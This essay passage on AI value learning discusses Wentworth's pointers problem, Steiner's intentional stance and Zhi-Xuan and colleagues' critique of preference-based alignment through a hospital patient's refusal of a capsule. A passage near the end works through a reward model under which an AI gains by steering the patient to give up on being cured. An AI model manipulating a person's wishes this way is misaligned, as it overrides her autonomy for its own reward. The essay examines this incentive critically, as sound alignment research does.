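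An AI that tries to help a person will make her mistakes if it reasons with her model of the world. If it uses its own, better model instead, that model may contain nothing that her wishes are about. The *pointers problem* is Wentworth's name for the task of finding what, if anything, corresponds to the variables in her model.

A neural predictor must work out which of the patient's brain states are thoughts about poison, and then what counts as poison in its own model of the world. That model might describe the drug by how it binds to proteins at each dose. Nearly every drug is lethal at some dose, and this one kills one patient in 100,000. If by "poison" she means something that somebody has put in the capsule to kill her, she is mistaken. But if she means anything that might kill her, she is right that the drug is poison and wrong about how likely it is to kill her.

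Suppose she has another reason for refusing. She thinks her dead husband's ghost visits her at night and that the drug will drive him away. The AI can't preserve the visits if there is no ghost. If it faked them, she would think her wish had come true when it hadn't. It could try to work out what she would want if she stopped believing in ghosts. She might want to feel close to her husband, or she might decide there was nothing left to want, and her present wish doesn't settle which of these the AI should go by.

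Knowing everything the patient would do would not solve the problem either. Wentworth points out that behaviour depends only on a person's estimates. If two capsules look alike to the patient and nothing else she can observe differs, she will treat them alike, even if one contains an antibiotic and the other cyanide. Her behaviour therefore can't show directly that she cares what the capsule really contains.

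Some concepts, unlike that of a ghost, may have counterparts in the AI's model. Wentworth thinks that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise the pattern we call trees, because examining one tree tells you about others. Poison probably passes the same test, because if one guest falls ill after eating the fish, you learn something about the others who ate it. A theorem that Wentworth later proved with Lorell gives conditions under which one model's variables must be recoverable from another's. It doesn't include a method for an AI to find those variables, or cover what the AI should do when a wish depends on a variable that fails the conditions.

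Wentworth makes an exception for AI systems that only imitate people, though he thinks they have other problems. A simulated patient would likewise think about the capsule in her own terms, so her designers wouldn't have to translate her concepts to get an answer. But if she answered "Yes, as long as it isn't poison", the AI would still have to find out what "poison" refers to in the world.

### Teaching an AI to see what people see

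Charlie Steiner's answer is to teach an AI a human-like intentional stance. In *The artificial intentional stance*, he imagines programming an AI to learn that you want to eat a strawberry. He thinks the AI would fail if it built the most accurate model of the world it could and was then given a rule that one object in the model, you, is an agent with desires. The intentional stance is "sort of infectious", he writes, because to understand that you want to eat a strawberry, the AI also has to understand "eat" and "strawberry" as you do. He compares this with the psychologist James Gibson's idea of *affordances*, the possibilities for action that we see in things. Most people see a door as something to open or lock, while a burglar may see a way round it. The patient sees a capsule as something to swallow, spit out or hide under her tongue, and a description of its chemistry leaves out those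 possibilities.

Steiner says that assistance games need such a stance too. They assume that an agent produces the behaviour the AI learns from, but the whole universe produces the AI's inputs. On the ward, the word "no" reaches the AI's microphone because of the patient's fear, her fever, the nurse's tone of voice and a hospital rule that staff must ask. An AI powerful enough to model all of this might attribute the "no" to an agent made up of the patient, the nurse and the rule book, and then try to help that combination, which isn't a person.

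Steiner argues that training for accuracy alone won't produce the stance, because the AI already has another model that predicts better. He also doubts that limiting the AI's resources would be enough to lead it to our concepts. People may think in terms of beliefs and desires because it is efficient, but their psychological models have changed over history, so efficiency evidently allows more than one.

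So Steiner concludes that the AI has to learn from people how people see one another. He ends by wondering how far one could get by asking GPT-2, an early language model, what the human wants. Later models have learned from human writing to track what characters like Noor believe, so they have part of this stance, though it is fragile. But an AI that copies how we understand one another will also copy our mistakes. For example, a Victorian doctor might have put the patient's refusal down to hysteria.

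### Whether preferences are the right thing to respect

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to matching an AI to people's preferences. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, without the reasons for the ranking. They think people construct preferences from values such as health, honesty and beauty. In their model, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another if she can, and then decides.

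Suppose the patient now accepts that the capsule is an antibiotic, but still refuses it because it would make her drowsy for weeks. An AI that knew only that she ranks refusing above taking it would have no basis for suggesting an alternative. If it knew that she wanted a clear head for her daughter's visits, it could look for an antibiotic that didn't make her drowsy. The AI could use her reasons to infer how she would probably rank an option that nobody has yet offered her.

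A person may also be unable to rank some options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a prosperous country without political freedom. She may think neither is better, but also that they aren't equally good. A utility function gives every option a number, so it can't represent this.

One reply is that utility functions are more flexible than this suggests, since they can assign value to a person's whole history, including things like keeping a promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this but point out that too many utility functions would then fit whatever the person did, as with the woman in the rain. Another reply is to treat each value as a weighted feature of an outcome. They answer that this assumes people can always trade one value against another. It also makes values look simpler than they are, since to judge whether an act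 was helpful you have to work out what the person was trying to do.

A defender could also appeal to informed preferences. These deal well with the patient's belief about poison, but less well with changes in what she values. After months in bed, she might stop wanting to go home, perhaps because she has come to accept the ward, or perhaps because being there has worn her down. Her later preferences needn't be any better informed than her earlier ones, so the AI can't choose between them on that ground. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do accept that a single score works for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

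They would rather align an AI with standards for its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, they suggest, doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, helps her with hard choices without claiming to know the best answer, and lets her values change without manipulating them. They argue that human feedback already works somewhat like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they would enjoy it themselves. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a similar case for richer models of value, and applies it to institutions as well as AI.

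A defender of preferences might answer that people's preferences still determine which standards they choose. That is partly true, but people who want different things can also agree on a standard because each of them has reason to accept it. Hospitals already have such standards. In England, the law treats a patient as able to decide about her treatment if she can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate her decision. Under that law, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that she is unable to decide.

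An AI that followed this rule would not have to measure preferences, but it would still have to find out whether the patient understood what the capsule was. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept something similar, since they want assistants to model how people think and decide. Their criticism counts against reducing what someone wants to a ranking or a number. It gives an AI no reason to stop attributing beliefs and desires to people, and some reason to consider other parts of their psychology as well.

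### Seeing the pattern and caring about it

An AI could understand the patient perfectly and do nothing to help her. Suppose a greedy nephew stands to inherit her house. He also needs to know that she wants to live and thinks the capsule is poison, so that he can tell her she is right and she won't take it. He understands her aim and her mistake as well as a good doctor does, but he takes Strawson's objective attitude towards her.

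A system can give a patient some protection without understanding her. If a drug cabinet opens only when she presses a button, she can veto a drug even though the lock has no information about her beliefs. But the lock will also enforce a veto that rests on a mistake, and it can't explain the mistake to her.

Steiner says that a model of people is no good unless it affects an AI's planning or motivation. The AI's designers have to be able to find whatever in the AI represents what the patient wants and make its goals depend on it. The experiments on language models show how one might find such a representation, but not that a language model that represents what Noor believes about her milk tends to tell her the truth about it.

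The way the goals depend on that state matters as well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an AI that earns a reward *R*(*s*, *c*) for being in situation *s* when the user's current instruction is *c*, and that tries to maximise the total

*U* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *R*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *c*<sub>*t*</sub>).

Suppose the AI can earn 3 points an hour while the patient's instruction is "cure me" and 5 while it is "leave me in peace". It will earn more if it can get her to give up on being cured. Such an AI represents what she wants and tries to satisfy it, but it has a reason to replace her wishes with easier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building an AI that compares outcomes only when the sequence of instructions is the same, so that it has no preference about which instructions she gives, but they say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

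Dennett's argument concerns whether the Martians see a pattern in what people do, but even if they saw it, they might not care about it. A Martian could learn English, work out that the patient wants to live and is wrong about the capsule, and still have no wish to tell her.
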